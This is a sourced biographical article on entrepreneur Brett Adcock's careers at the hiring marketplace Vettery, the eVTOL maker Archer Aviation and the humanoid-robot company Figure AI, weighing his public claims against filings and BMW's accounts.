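# Brett Adcock's career: Vettery, Archer Aviation and Figure AI

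## Early career and the Vettery hiring marketplace, to 2018

Brett Adcock (born April 6, 1986) is an American entrepreneur and the founder and chief executive of Figure AI, a California company that builds humanoid robots, which have legs, arms and hands and are meant to work in places designed for people. Investors last valued Figure at $39 billion, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Before Figure, Adcock, who did not train as a roboticist, started the recruiting website Vettery and the electric aircraft maker Archer Aviation with Adam Goldstein. The sale of Vettery first gave him money of his own to invest.

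Adcock grew up on a corn and soybean farm outside Moweaqua, a small town in Illinois, and graduated at the top of his high school class. He started his first web businesses at 16, according to *High-tech entrepreneur Brett Adcock on Figure, Archer, and early success*, a 2023 New Atlas profile based on an interview with him. Sproule (2023), in *AI is up and walking*, an article for the University of Florida's business school, gives his age as 15. Adcock began at Florida in industrial engineering, switched to business and graduated in 2008. Sproule also lists Vettery among the companies he developed as a student, but that cannot be right because no other account dates the company to before 2012.

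Adcock described these early ventures to New Atlas as one-person companies. They included a shop for outdoor electronics, a site called Street of Walls that prepared people for finance job interviews, a mobile job-application service and a video-interviewing site. Some made money and others failed. But Goldstein said in *Growing My Business by Bringing New Tech to Recruiting*, an interview from about 2017, that in 2009 he and Adcock started a blog on getting finance jobs, and then experimented with video interviewing, mobile applications and applicant-tracking software. The blog is almost certainly Street of Walls. If so, the site had two founders, and Adcock would have started it in his early twenties, after university.

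Adcock and Goldstein had the same Florida business degree, though Goldstein earned his in 2001. They worked together at a hedge fund, where they researched and invested in recruiting and staffing companies. Goldstein said the blog grew out of frustration with how badly prepared the fund's applicants were, and that the interest in recruiting grew from there. He and Adcock came to see recruiting as a very large industry run by brokers who had little reason to adopt new technology.

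### From recruiters' software to a marketplace

Vettery's first product was software for outside recruiting firms. Growth was slow, and Adcock told New Atlas that the company changed direction several times. In the last change, which he called "quite a desperate pivot", Vettery dropped the recruiters and set out to replace them by putting job seekers and employers on one site.

That history explains most of the disagreement over when Vettery began. New Atlas dates Adcock's idea to early 2012. Goldstein led the company from November 2012, according to *Adam Goldstein*, a biographical page from the Milken Institute. *UF Warrington alumni taking intracity travel to new heights* (Alsup, 2021) gives 2013 as the founding year, as does the trade site RecruitingDaily, which adds that Vettery started with about $1 million in seed funding. The company could have been founded in 2013 on an idea from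 2012. The marketplace opened in early 2015 and officially launched that June.

At the start of 2015, Vettery specialized in placing people at investment banks, private equity firms and hedge funds, and had begun to branch into technology. But Goldstein said the marketplace opened in New York with only technology jobs. Finance was probably Vettery's existing business, and technology was where it tried the marketplace model.

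### How the marketplace worked

A talent marketplace is a website where employers search for vetted candidates and approach them, and pay when they hire. On Vettery the process began with an application from the job seeker, who paid nothing at any stage. Vettery turned most applicants away. Goldstein said that an algorithm and human reviewers together accepted fewer than 5% of more than 10,000 applications a month. (He also said that Vettery was adding thousands of engineers every month, which is hard to square with that: 5% of 10,000 is 500.)

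Each candidate Vettery accepted had a "Talent Executive", an employee who asked what they wanted from their next job and prepared them for interviews. The candidate's profile showed employers a résumé, desired pay and preferred role. Vettery promised to hide the profile from the candidate's current employer.

Employers logged in to Vettery, looked through people who had already said they were open to offers, and requested interviews. Candidates compared the requests and chose which to pursue. Vettery carried no job advertisements and took no job specifications from companies, the founders told AlleyWatch in 2016. Software suggested candidates based on the kinds of people an employer had liked before and the jobs it was trying to fill. Adcock recalled that machine learning was part of the plan from the launch. Goldstein said the deep technical work began only once the marketplace was established.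 The harder problem at first, he said, was attracting enough employers and job seekers at the same time, since neither group would stay without the other. To attract users, the founders called and emailed everyone they knew and sent cupcakes.

Employers could pay in two ways:

- **Per hire.** Looking was free. An employer that hired someone paid 15% of the person's first-year salary, and could have the money back if the hire did not work out within 90 days.
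- **Subscription.** For $3,000 to $10,000 a month, depending on its size and needs, an employer could hire as many people as it liked.

The fee for one hire at a salary of $120,000 was $18,000, so a year of the cheapest subscription cost as much as two such hires. This fits what the founders told AlleyWatch, that the per-hire plan suited companies looking for one or two people. Vettery also paid candidates $1,000 if they were hired through the site and $1,500 for referring someone who was hired.

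Vettery differed from a recruiting agency in who did the searching. Goldstein said an agency sends an employer two or three résumés at a time, so the employer never sees the wider field. Vettery showed employers thousands of candidates at once, with their pay expectations, and let employers contact them directly. Its incentives differed less from an agency's than the founders suggested. Goldstein argued for subscriptions on the grounds that a recruiter paid by placement "will say and do almost anything" to get a candidate hired, but customers on Vettery's 15% plan also paid by placement. The company still offered that plan in October 2020, when, according to *Review of Vettery a Marketplace Hiring Platform* (Kidder, 2020), its staff told Kidder, a recruiter, that Vettery was not a staffing agency because agencies act as brokers.

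In August 2016 Goldstein predicted that the number of traditional recruiting companies would fall dramatically within five years. Dennis Smith, a recruiting manager at T-Mobile, told RecruitingDaily that such talk about the end of an industry was "just not reality" and that he expected headhunters to outlast his own career.

### Growth and the division of work

Vettery raised $1.7 million around its official launch in June 2015. On August 17, 2016, Vettery (2016) announced that it had raised another $9 million to expand to San Francisco and into new kinds of jobs, in a round led by the venture firms Greycroft Partners and Raine Ventures. The company had about 25 employees at the time and named Amazon, eBay, JP Morgan and Uber among its customers. The Swiss staffing company Adecco Group later bought Vettery (Adecco Group, 2018).

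| Date | Employers using Vettery | Where | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 200 | New York | Vettery |
| August 2016 | over 1,500 | New York, San Francisco | Vettery |
| About 2017 | over 2,000 | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | Goldstein |
| February 2018 | over 4,000 | seven US metropolitan areas | Adecco Group |

This growth was fast, but slower than the founders described. Adcock told New Atlas that after the marketplace launched, users were "doubling week over week for quite a while". The number of employers grew from 200 to 1,500 in 18 months, a little under three doublings. He may have been counting job seekers, or only the first weeks. The forecasts were also too high. The August 2016 press release put Vettery on course for more than 5,000 companies by early 2017, but a year after that target date it had a little over 4,000. In the AlleyWatch interview about the same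 funding round, the founders aimed for 3,000 within six months.

A larger discrepancy appears in the figures Adcock's 2023 profile gives for 2017: 300 staff, about 20,000 customers and some 30,000 interviews a month. The customer figure is five times the number of employers that Adecco announced in February 2018, though "customers" might include individual hiring managers or job seekers. Adecco's figure is the safer measure of the business's size because it was published at the time, by a listed company addressing its investors.

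The founders' individual roles at Vettery are harder to establish. Goldstein was the chief executive. FinSMEs' *Vettery Closes $9M Series A Funding* (2016) described him as leading the company, and he is the only founder quoted in the press release about the round. Adcock gave interviews alongside him, and according to the New Atlas profile, the idea was Adcock's. Goldstein says both of them built software products before Vettery, and he uses "we" for nearly everything after that. The evidence supports calling Adcock a co-founder who helped lead the company, but not crediting him with running it alone or with any particular part of the product.

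### The sale to Adecco

Adecco announced its purchase of Vettery on February 20, 2018. Adecco's main business was temporary staffing, and it wanted a larger share of the market for permanent professional jobs, which it put at €25 billion. That market brought in about 1% of its revenue, according to Recruiter's *FINANCIALS* (2018), a report on the group's results. Vettery by then covered technology, sales and finance. Both founders were to stay and lead it, reporting to Adecco's regional head for professional staffing in North America, the UK and Ireland.

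Adecco did not disclose the terms. TechCrunch reported at the time that the price was a little over $100 million, citing an unnamed source with knowledge of the deal. Goldstein's Milken Institute biography gives it as "over $100 million". The figure of $110 million comes from later profiles of the founders, by Alsup in 2021 and by Sproule and New Atlas in 2023. These could all be the same price, rounded differently. In *You're (Not) Hired*, the trade journalist Burns (2020) still called $100 million a rumor and noted that the mix of cash and shares was unclear.

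None of these accounts gives the amount Adcock received, which can only have been part of the price because he had a co-founder and outside investors. Vettery had raised $11.9 million over three rounds, which was little by the standards of the industry. Goldstein's biography gives the total as less than $10 million, but the $1.7 million and $9 million rounds alone add up to $10.7 million.

Adcock told New Atlas that the sale gave him "a personal balance sheet to go after some harder problems". He and Goldstein founded Archer in October 2018, while they were still running Vettery.

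### What became of Vettery

The founders' departure became public in March 2020, Burns reported, and Josh Brenner, who had joined as chief product officer a few months earlier, took over as chief executive. Vettery's placements had risen 80% in 2019, according to Adecco's annual report.

In November 2020 Vettery bought Hired, a rival founded in 2012 that had raised more than $130 million and had once been valued at more than $500 million. Hired was short of cash, and its board had been trying to sell it since the start of the year. Neither side disclosed the price, but Burns considered the deal a fire sale. He blamed Hired's troubles partly on its use of human advisers alongside the software, because staff costs rise more than software costs as the number of customers grows. But Vettery's Talent Executives did much the same job. The main difference between the companies in 2020, when employers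 were cutting back on permanent hiring, was that Vettery had a large parent to fund its expansion, while Hired had run out of investors.

Vettery took the name of Hired, the company it had bought. Hired (2021) announced in April 2021 that it had absorbed Vettery into a single site with more than 17,000 employers. Adcock and Goldstein had built Vettery to take business from recruiting agencies, but from June 14, 2024, Adecco stopped running Hired as a separate business and made it part of its professional recruiting arm, LHH Recruitment Solutions, according to Staffing Industry Analysts' *Adecco incorporating Hired into LHH business* (2024).

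## Archer Aviation: founding, stock market listing and departure, 2018 to 2022

An eVTOL, or electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft, rises like a helicopter and then flies forward on a wing like an airplane. The change from hovering to winged flight, which engineers call "transition", is the hardest part of flying it. Several electric motors replace the helicopter's engine, so the failure of one need not bring the aircraft down, and there are fewer parts to maintain. Developers hope this will make eVTOLs safe, quiet and cheap enough to work as air taxis over city traffic. Archer's planned model would carry a pilot and four passengers up to 60 miles at close to 150 miles per hour, according to *Archer Aviation*, an eVTOL Insights article on the founders' split.

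Neither Adcock nor Goldstein had built an aircraft when they founded Archer in October 2018. Adcock wanted to spend his Vettery money on harder problems, but that does not explain why he chose aircraft. He announced only around the end of 2021 that he was learning to fly. The founders began by giving a research grant to the University of Florida, where they had both studied, and then hired people who knew the field. Tom Muniz, who became vice president of engineering in December 2019, had spent more than eight years at the eVTOL company Kitty Hawk and five months at another, Wisk.

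Archer came out of secrecy in May 2020 and raised $50.4 million between July and October that year. Archer Aviation's *2022 Proxy Statement* (2022) lists each insider's investment. Adcock paid $2 million through his investment company, Hight Drive Growth, and converted an earlier loan of about $1.06 million into shares. Goldstein invested the same amounts. The entrepreneur Marc Lore invested about $10 million, more than the two founders combined.

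The two co-chief executives had identical salaries, bonuses and share awards. Archer reported pay of $146.3 million for each in 2021, but $145.6 million of that was the estimated value of restricted stock units, promises of shares that depended mostly on targets Archer had yet to meet. FLYING's *CEO Shakeup at Major eVTOL Developer Archer Aviation* called Adcock the company's public face and noted that he featured in dozens of its videos.

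### Going public through Atlas Crest

Archer went public by merging with Atlas Crest Investment Corp., a SPAC (a listed shell company that holds investors' cash for a merger with a private company). The two companies signed their agreement on February 10, 2021.

That month United Airlines also provisionally agreed to buy up to 200 of Archer's aircraft for $1 billion. More than a year later Archer still warned shareholders that United could cancel the order and that the two companies had yet to agree on important terms. United was also an investor in Archer and held warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, so the order was weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected airline would have been. In August 2022 United paid a $10 million deposit for 100 aircraft, according to Archer Aviation's *Archer Announces Second Quarter 2022 Results* (2022). The deposit was 2% of the price,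 based on the $5 million per aircraft implied by the original order.

To add to the shell company's cash, Archer and Atlas Crest arranged a private sale of 60 million shares at $10 each, for $600 million. United bought $25 million of the shares and Lore bought $10 million, while Adcock and Goldstein each agreed to buy $1 million. The carmaker Stellantis, Archer's manufacturing partner, also invested.

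The merger closed on September 16, 2021. A subsidiary of Atlas Crest merged into the original Archer, which became a subsidiary of Atlas Crest. Atlas Crest then took the name Archer Aviation Inc., and its shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

Accounts of the money raised differ by about 1%. AIN, an aviation trade publication, estimated it at $847 million, while DroneDJ's *Archer cofounder resigns as its eVTOL air taxi pursues certification* gave $857 million, which is probably the same sum as the $858 million reported elsewhere. The higher figure is safer because AIN called its own an estimate. The private sale raised $600 million, and the remaining $250 million or so was cash left in the shell by investors who had not asked for their money back.

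Two valuations of Archer are in circulation, $2.7 billion and $1.7 billion, probably because Archer and Atlas Crest rewrote their agreement on July 29, 2021. The higher figure probably comes from the February agreement and the lower one from the July version. If so, Archer's agreed value fell by more than a third before it reached the stock market.

### One hover and a lawsuit

Archer had not flown an aircraft when it listed on the stock market. AIN reported that its two-seat demonstrator, Maker, hovered briefly on December 16, 2021, and had not flown again when Adcock stepped down as co-chief executive the following April. DroneDJ described successful trials continuing into May, but eVTOL Insights supported AIN's account, reporting that Archer was then about to resume flights after a gap of nearly six months. Archer nonetheless told shareholders in March 2022 that it would have its four-passenger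 aircraft certified and be ready to carry passengers in 2024.

Wisk, a Boeing-backed rival where Muniz had worked, sued in 2021, accusing Archer of illegally obtaining trade secrets and using them to design a similar aircraft. Archer denied the allegations. A criminal investigation centered on Jing Xue, an engineer who had moved from Wisk to Archer. Federal prosecutors decided in early 2022 not to bring charges. Archer cited that decision in its defense, but Wisk continued its civil suit, which required less proof than a criminal case.

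The companies settled in August 2023, more than a year after Adcock had left, so no court decided whether Archer took the secrets. According to TipRanks' *wisk aero archer boeing to settle litigation on undisclosed terms*, they kept the terms private, but they announced a partnership at the same time. Archer agreed to use only Wisk's technology for self-flying versions of its aircraft, and Boeing invested in Archer.

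### Two departures in four weeks

Adcock stopped serving as co-chief executive on April 13, 2022, according to Archer Aviation's *Current Report* (2022) of April 18, the day the company announced that Goldstein would run it alone. Adcock was to stay on the board. He signed a separation agreement on April 28, and on May 9 the board received his letter resigning as a director with immediate effect. The company disclosed the resignation in its *Current Report* (2022) of May 10 without giving a reason.

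Archer Aviation (2022) said the April change to a single chief executive would "help simplify its operating structure" as it moved toward flight testing and certification. That is a sensible reason to have one chief executive instead of two, but it does not explain why Goldstein stayed rather than Adcock, or why Adcock also left the board.

In a post on April 19, Adcock called the departure "bittersweet" and promised news of his plans within months. When FLYING asked for more, he replied that he was "not able to comment" beyond what he had posted.

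Adcock's May post announcing his resignation appeared in two versions. DroneDJ noted that some reports quoted the first, in which he mentioned differences with other directors over the company's direction. eVTOL Insights reported that this version went up on May 9 and that he later deleted it. The version that remained online covered only his work at Archer and his wish to start something new. Archer told DroneDJ it was disappointed that he had announced his resignation on social media instead of coordinating with the company, but it did not address the supposed disagreement.

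Archer's official position was that Adcock did not resign over a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices. US securities rules have a separate paragraph for directors who resign for that reason, and Archer's filing reported his resignation under the ordinary paragraph. If the accounts of the deleted post are right, Adcock at first told the public something different.

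DroneDJ speculated that Adcock thought Archer was moving too fast, but nobody quoted him as saying so. It is still not known what the directors disagreed about, whether they pushed him out, or whether he had already decided to leave before April 13.

Adcock received severance of two years' salary, twice his target bonus and two years of health insurance premiums. His employment contract provided for these if Archer dismissed him without cause or if he resigned for what the contract defined as a good reason. Archer therefore did not treat him as someone who had simply quit, although companies can also agree to such terms so that an executive leaves quietly.

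### The severance and the shares

Adcock's cash severance came to $3.36 million: $1.2 million in salary, $600,000 in place of bonuses, about $65,000 for insurance and $1.5 million that his contract did not require. This matches the $3.4 million that Archer Aviation recorded as a one-time cost for co-chief executive severance. In return, Adcock gave up any legal claims against the company and accepted 12 months of limits on selling his shares.

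The shares were worth far more than the cash. In September 2021 each founder had received 20,009,224 restricted stock units in four equal parts, and the first part vested just before the merger closed. Adcock forfeited that part, 5,002,306 units, on April 14, 2022, the day after his job ended, while Goldstein kept his. PortfolioSavvy's *Brett Adcock* (2022) reproduces the Form 4, the notice that insiders must file when their holdings change. Archer had not yet delivered the shares for Adcock's forfeited units, which were worth about $20 million at the April 18 closing price of $3.97.

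Adcock could still receive the other three parts if Archer met their targets within 15 months. The separation agreement also brought forward two years of vesting on his other shares, of which about 5.3 million had not yet vested. This was worth up to $21 million at the April price, roughly what he had forfeited. His contract already provided for the faster vesting, and Archer did not describe it as an exchange for what he had forfeited.

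After the forfeiture, Adcock had 31,915,625 Class B shares, which carried ten votes each, and 100,000 ordinary Class A shares. The Class B shares were worth about $127 million at the April price and $96 million at Archer's September 2022 price of $3. They also gave him 36% of the votes, though he no longer helped run the company.

One claim about this fortune is that Adcock sold nine figures' worth of Archer stock, meaning at least $100 million, in 2022. Five of his Form 4 filings from that year report the following sales:

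| Dates in 2022 | Shares sold | Proceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 19–20 | 167,370 | $505,676 | PortfolioSavvy |
| September 23 and 26 | 200,000 | $557,410 | PortfolioSavvy |
| September 27–28 | 196,047 | $551,544 | PortfolioSavvy |
| November 30 – December 1 | 240,000 | $588,636 | PortfolioSavvy |
| December 2 and 5 | 169,584 | $420,580 | PortfolioSavvy |
| **Total** | **973,001** | **$2,623,846** | |

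These were not his only sales that year, but his holdings limited how much more he could have sold. Between April and December 5, the date of his last reported sale of 2022, Hight Drive's Class B holding fell by 2,450,000 shares, and it also disposed of its 100,000 Class A shares. To raise $100 million, those 2.55 million shares would have had to sell for about $39 each. At $2.70, the average price of the sales in the table, his total for the year would be around $7 million. The $100 million claim is too high by more than a factor of ten, and may come from confusing what Adcock owned in 2022 with what he sold.

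Adcock sold much more in 2023, after the 12-month limits ended. In four trading days that June he sold nearly 3.9 million shares for $12.7 million, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Brett Adcock* (2023) and its copy of a later filing. InvestorPlace's *Founder Brett Adcock Just Sold Archer Aviation (ACHR) Stock* reported that by August 23, 2023 he had 11.51 million shares left, or 5.5% of the company. It put sales by all Archer insiders since the listing at $60.69 million, so by its count Adcock's own sales were still below $100 million. By then he was funding a new company, Figure, partly with his own money.

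### Archer in late 2026

Archer missed the 2024 target it still had when Adcock left. By November 2026, its production aircraft, Midnight, had not completed a transition with a pilot aboard. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026) reported that Goldstein expected this to happen by the end of the year. Archer must complete a piloted transition before it can finish certification and carry paying passengers. EconoTimes' *Archer Plans Piloted Midnight Flights in Los Angeles After FAA Approval* (2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had granted a certificate that lets Archer begin piloted flights in Los Angeles, but the company was still preparing for passenger service. It forecast revenue of $5 million to $6 million and an adjusted loss of at least $185 million for the last quarter of 2026.

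On December 1, 2026, Archer completed the purchase of three Boeing subsidiaries: its old opponent Wisk, the airspace software company SkyGrid and the military drone maker Insitu. Insitu brings in more than $200 million a year and will now be Archer's largest source of revenue. Archer paid in shares, which made Boeing its largest shareholder, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). Those shares were worth about $972 million when the companies announced the deal in August and $545 million when it closed. Archer's stock was at $3.51 that day, below its price in the week Adcock stepped down and about a third of what he and the other private investors had paid in 2021.

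## Founding Figure and financing it, 2022 to September 2025

According to Contrary Research, Adcock founded Figure in Sunnyvale, California, in 2022, the year he left Archer. He kept the company out of public view until March 2, 2023. Entrepreneur's *Figure Humanoid Robot Startup Comes Out of Stealth* reported that his announcement that day promised "One robot for every human on the planet".

### The case for a human-shaped robot

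Adcock explained his reasoning in a 2023 interview, New Atlas' *Getting philosophical with future robot overlord Brett Adcock*. In his view, people have built their surroundings to fit their own bodies, with bins that have lips for fingers to grip and tools that fit a hand. A robot of the same shape could therefore start work in an Amazon warehouse without Amazon changing the walkways or the bins. He argued that a robot of any other shape could do only some of the jobs.

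He also argued that labor was short. He said the companies he visited could not fill hard jobs at $20 an hour, and the people they did hire kept leaving. A labor shortage is a reason to automate, but not a reason to prefer a robot with legs. Adcock's case for legs relied on cost as well as fit. He reasoned that a manufacturer with a different robot for every job makes few of each, so each one is expensive. With a single design, it could make enormous numbers and train one AI system on the data from all of them. Adcock conceded that a humanoid "won't be the best at every single thing", but expected the range of jobs it could do to matter more.

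The weakness in this argument is that the savings come only once the robot can do many jobs. Adcock said in New Atlas' *High-tech renaissance man Brett Adcock on Figure's humanoid robots* in May 2023 that the first jobs would be indoors, with little variation and no customers nearby. He also said that simple wheeled robots already worked in warehouses. A humanoid's versatility is least useful in such jobs, because a machine designed for a single task can often do them.

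Adcock also published a "master plan" on Figure's website, in which he called "positively affecting the future of humanity" the moral priority of the time and said the company would need billions of dollars, according to Entrepreneur. Figure would first build a complete humanoid, then supply robots to businesses before households, with the long-term aim of making manual labor optional. Adcock told New Atlas that he did not expect robots to take jobs on a mass scale soon, but he thought they would eventually do everything at least as well as people, which would make some form of universal basic income almost a requirement. Asked how he would help prevent the worst outcomes, he said he did not know and suggested that good intentions would be important.

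He was firmer about military uses, saying in the same interview that Figure would do "no military work ever" and did not reply to the armed forces that contacted it. He called this part of the company's mandate, though he thought humanoids would probably be well suited to warfare. He described a rule for Figure's own work but did not explain how the company would stop a customer from passing robots on to an army.

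### Adcock's money and the first robot

Adcock paid for Figure's start himself, but the amount is uncertain. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, reports a seed investment of $100 million. That is hard to reconcile with his known earnings. New Atlas credited him with nine-figure wealth from the sale of Vettery, but *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a Chinese commentary on an October 2026 Forbes article, puts his proceeds at $30 million. His cash severance from Archer and his 2022 sales of Archer shares add roughly $10 million before tax.

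He may have borrowed against his remaining Archer shares, or promised money that he paid in later. The amount may also be wrong. Sacra puts Figure's total fundraising by 2025 at $1.75 billion, which is about the sum of the three later rounds without any seed money.

As at Archer, Adcock entered a field that was new to him and hired people with experience in it. Figure had 50 employees by May 2023. Michael Rose, who worked on the software that controls the robot's movement, had spent ten years at Boston Dynamics, whose Atlas was the best-known humanoid at the time. The head of batteries had done the same job on a Tesla car, and the motor team had built the drive unit for the electric carmaker Lucid. Others came from Google's robotics group, Amazon and the self-driving car company Cruise. Adcock admired Boston Dynamics' engineering, but he pointed out that Atlas had remained a research project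 for a decade, and he wanted to be the one to sell a humanoid.

Figure designed its own actuators, the motorized units that move a robot's joints, because Adcock found none on the market good enough for a company that hoped to make 10,000 robots a year. The first model, Figure 01, was to stand 5 feet 6 inches tall, weigh 132 pounds, carry 44 pounds and work for up to five hours on a charge. A prototype was moving by May 2023. In October the company announced that the robot could walk, after about a year of development, according to Sproule.

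New Atlas reported in May 2023 that Figure planned to have a robot in commercial use the following year. Adcock was more cautious in the interview itself, saying that paid, useful work "could be next year, could be the year after". Figure's robots had only a short factory trial in 2024 and did not begin regular production work until 2025.

### From $70 million to a $39 billion valuation

Figure raised $70 million in May 2023. In February 2024 it raised $675 million from Microsoft, Nvidia, the OpenAI Startup Fund, Jeff Bezos and others at a valuation of $2.6 billion. OODA Loop reported that Adcock still owned about half the company and estimated his fortune at $1.4 billion, including his remaining Archer shares. Nearly all of that was his stake in Figure, which he could not easily sell.

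On September 16, 2025, Figure (2025) announced a third round, its Series C, with more than $1 billion in "committed capital", meaning money that investors had promised. The round valued Figure at $39 billion with the new money included, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. Parkway Venture Capital led the round, and the other investors included Nvidia, Brookfield Asset Management, Intel Capital, Qualcomm Ventures and Align Ventures. Sacra also lists Microsoft, Bezos and the OpenAI Startup Fund, but Figure's announcement does not name them among the significant investors. Sacra may have carried them over from the 2024 round.

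Parkway and Align were much less prominent than Nvidia, but they were supposed to provide most of the money. Figure set out to raise $1.5 billion, and 周 reports that its term sheet reserved $1.2 billion of that for the two firms. (周 gives the target as $15 billion, almost certainly by mistake, since Reuters reported $1.5 billion in February 2025.) Neither firm had enough assets to cover its share, so they raised the rest through special-purpose vehicles, funds that pool money from several investors to invest in one company. Align accepted investments as small as $100,000.

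The reserved share was 80% of the planned round. If the two firms raised close to that amount, the famous companies in the announcement contributed only a small part of the money, and most of it came through pools whose investors usually learn less about a company than those who negotiate with it directly. The $39 billion valuation may still be right, but Nvidia's participation is weaker evidence for it than the announcement implied.

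According to a memo sent to investors in one of these vehicles, Figure would reach $9 billion in annual recurring revenue if it deployed 100,000 robots over four years, or $90,000 per robot per year. A person working full-time at $20 an hour, the wage Adcock had mentioned in 2023, earns about $42,000, so each robot would have to replace the wages of more than two such workers. A robot that worked day and night might manage that, but Figure's longest known factory job ran for one ten-hour shift a day.

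Figure's public target was also 100,000 robots, Demaitre (2025) reported when the round was announced. Adcock had said that two customers, BMW and one he did not name, might take that many. Some speculated that the second was the delivery company UPS. But a spokesperson for the UPS drivers' union said UPS had not notified it of any test of Figure's robots, 周 reports. The union says UPS must give notice of any test that could affect its members.

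By October 2026, according to a member of its board, Figure was completing an extension of its Series C worth billions of dollars. The company would not confirm that it was raising funds.

### The break with OpenAI

In February 2024, OpenAI invested in Figure and agreed to develop AI models for humanoid robots with the company. Adcock had said in 2023 that language models would eventually give robots the general understanding they needed to work in homes, though he thought the first warehouse jobs could do without it. The agreement therefore mattered more to his long-term plan than to Figure's first factory work.

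The partnership with OpenAI lasted less than a year. Adcock ended it in February 2025, and Figure attributed the decision to a breakthrough in its own AI, according to Robotics Press. Figure said its team was making faster progress at training models for robots and did not want to hand that work to OpenAI. The company then used its own AI model, Helix, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movement.

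OpenAI gives a different account. It says Figure repeatedly missed agreed delivery dates and could not give OpenAI's researchers the hardware and software support they needed, 周 reports. OpenAI decided Figure was not a viable partner and told Adcock that it planned to invest more in developing its own robots.

Both accounts could be true. If Figure's engineers thought their own models were better, they had little reason to prioritize OpenAI's researchers. Neither company is neutral, since each presents the split as its own choice and OpenAI's plans made it a potential competitor to Figure.

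### One robot at a time at BMW

BMW was Figure's first commercial customer. Its factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is the best place to check Adcock's claims about his robots, because BMW has given its own account of the work. The companies announced their agreement on January 18, 2024. They would first look for suitable jobs and then bring robots to Spartanburg, according to Robophilosophy's *BMW Deploys Figure 03 in Spartanburg*. The agreement depended on milestones, and neither company disclosed its price or length.

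Figure 02, the second-generation robot, spent several weeks at the plant later in 2024, placing sheet-metal parts in a fixture. BMW Group called the trial a success but said that no Figure robots remained at the plant and that it had no definite timetable for bringing them back.

In early 2025 Adcock began to describe a much larger operation. Fortune (2025) compared his statements with what a BMW spokesperson, Steve Wilson, said about the same work:

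| Date | Adcock | BMW |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" | One robot at a time, practicing outside production hours |
| Early March 2025 | "We actually have them running everyday now" | Production work began at some point in March |
| March 31, 2025 | "This isn't a test" | One robot doing one task during production |

By BMW's account, the February statement was false. Adcock made it the same month Reuters reported that Figure was trying to raise $1.5 billion, so it could have mattered to investors. The early March statement may have been true if he meant practice runs. By the end of March the robot was doing production work, as he said.

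"End-to-end" was also an exaggeration, because the robot took metal parts from a container and placed them on a fixture, where conventional industrial robots welded them. Adcock had not answered Fortune's questions when the magazine published its article on April 6, 2025.

A video that Adcock posted on March 31 showed a second Figure robot standing idle beside the first. BMW would not tell Fortune what the second robot was for, but it later told Forbes that only one robot worked at a time and that the other was there to take over while the first recharged.

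### What the 2025 pilot achieved

Figure reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that, over 11 months, Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 X3 cars. BMW Group (2026) confirmed the number of cars but gave the length of the pilot as ten months. The company also said the project had demonstrated that humanoids can safely do precise, repetitive work under real production conditions.

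These numbers support BMW's description of a single working robot. Figure said the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, a schedule on which one robot would take 25 weeks to reach 1,250 hours. Figure also referred to six months of daily running. The pilot ended late in 2025, so full daily shifts probably began around the middle of the year, some months after Adcock said the robots were running every day.

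The number of cars makes the robot's work sound more impressive than it was. In each cycle, the robot put three metal parts in place for welding, so 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or one per car.

BMW's line required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, but 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours is an average of one every 150 seconds, a little over half the required pace. The robot may have met the 84-second limit while working and spent the rest of the time waiting for the line, or the hours may include tests and stoppages. Figure did not publish the robot's actual cycle times.

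Figure also did not say whether the robot met its targets of placing all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and needing no human intervention during a shift. It reported that the forearm failed more often than any other part, and that the company had redesigned the wrist electronics for Figure 03 as a result.

### Figure 03 in the logistics hall

BMW announced on June 25, 2026 that Figure 03, the next generation, was starting a different job at Spartanburg. The job was "sequencing", which means putting parts in the order the assembly line will need them. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers. The robot picks them out and places them in the slots of a trolley, which an automated vehicle takes to the workers who fit them to the cars.

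This is harder than loading sheet metal because the parts may have shifted or turned in the container, so the robot cannot repeat a fixed set of movements. It also has to step and keep its balance while it handles them. Figure said in *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) that the robot also pulled a heavy metal cart, using Helix 02, a newer version of its AI model, to coordinate its whole body. Sequencing is common in car factories, so a robot that could do it reliably would have many possible customers.

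Figure called the work a "first demonstration", and BMW's later account suggests it was little more than that. Adcock told Forbes that six to eight robots were at the plant and that he was fairly sure BMW was paying for all of them. 周 reports that BMW said it had tested two or three robots outside production, that the test was over, and that no Figure robots were then working at the plant. Four robots appeared in Figure's promotional video, but BMW said only one of them had completed the work. Figure had sent five to ten employees to help the filming go smoothly.

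BMW had contributed to the confusion in June, when it announced that it was "deploying" Figure 03 but did not say that the work would take place outside production. But in October Adcock still described a paid operation with several robots. BMW said only that the two companies were continuing to evaluate humanoid robots and share what they learned.

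## Adcock as Figure's chief executive and public face since October 2025

Adcock is Figure's main spokesman as well as its chief executive. He announces new robots and AI models on X, usually with a video, and gives interviews that can last two hours. In November 2026 he posted on X what he had told employees at a company meeting. He keeps few managers between himself and the engineers, although Figure now has 700 to 800 staff on its campus.

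Most of the public evidence about Figure comes from Adcock or the company's own films, and BMW is one of the few outsiders that could contradict him. Some of what he says is impossible to check, such as "We're building a new species here," which Afifi-Sabet (2026) featured in *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock*. But he also gives numbers and dates, which can be checked.

### From 350 robots to 1,000

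Figure unveiled Figure 03, its current robot, in October 2025. The company said in its launch post that it had redesigned the hardware and software for Helix, home use and mass production. The robot got new sensors and hands to suit Helix. For the home, Figure added soft coverings, wireless charging, better audio for conversation and a safer battery.

Figure builds the robot at BotQ, its own factory, where it planned to make up to 12,000 robots a year. Output so far has been well below that:

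| Date in 2026 | Figure 03 production | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | About 350 built in total | AlgeriaTech |
| Late April | One robot an hour | eWeek |
| July 23 | 1,000th robot announced | AlgeriaTech |
| Mid-November | "Well over a thousand" robots | Modern Robotics & A.I. |

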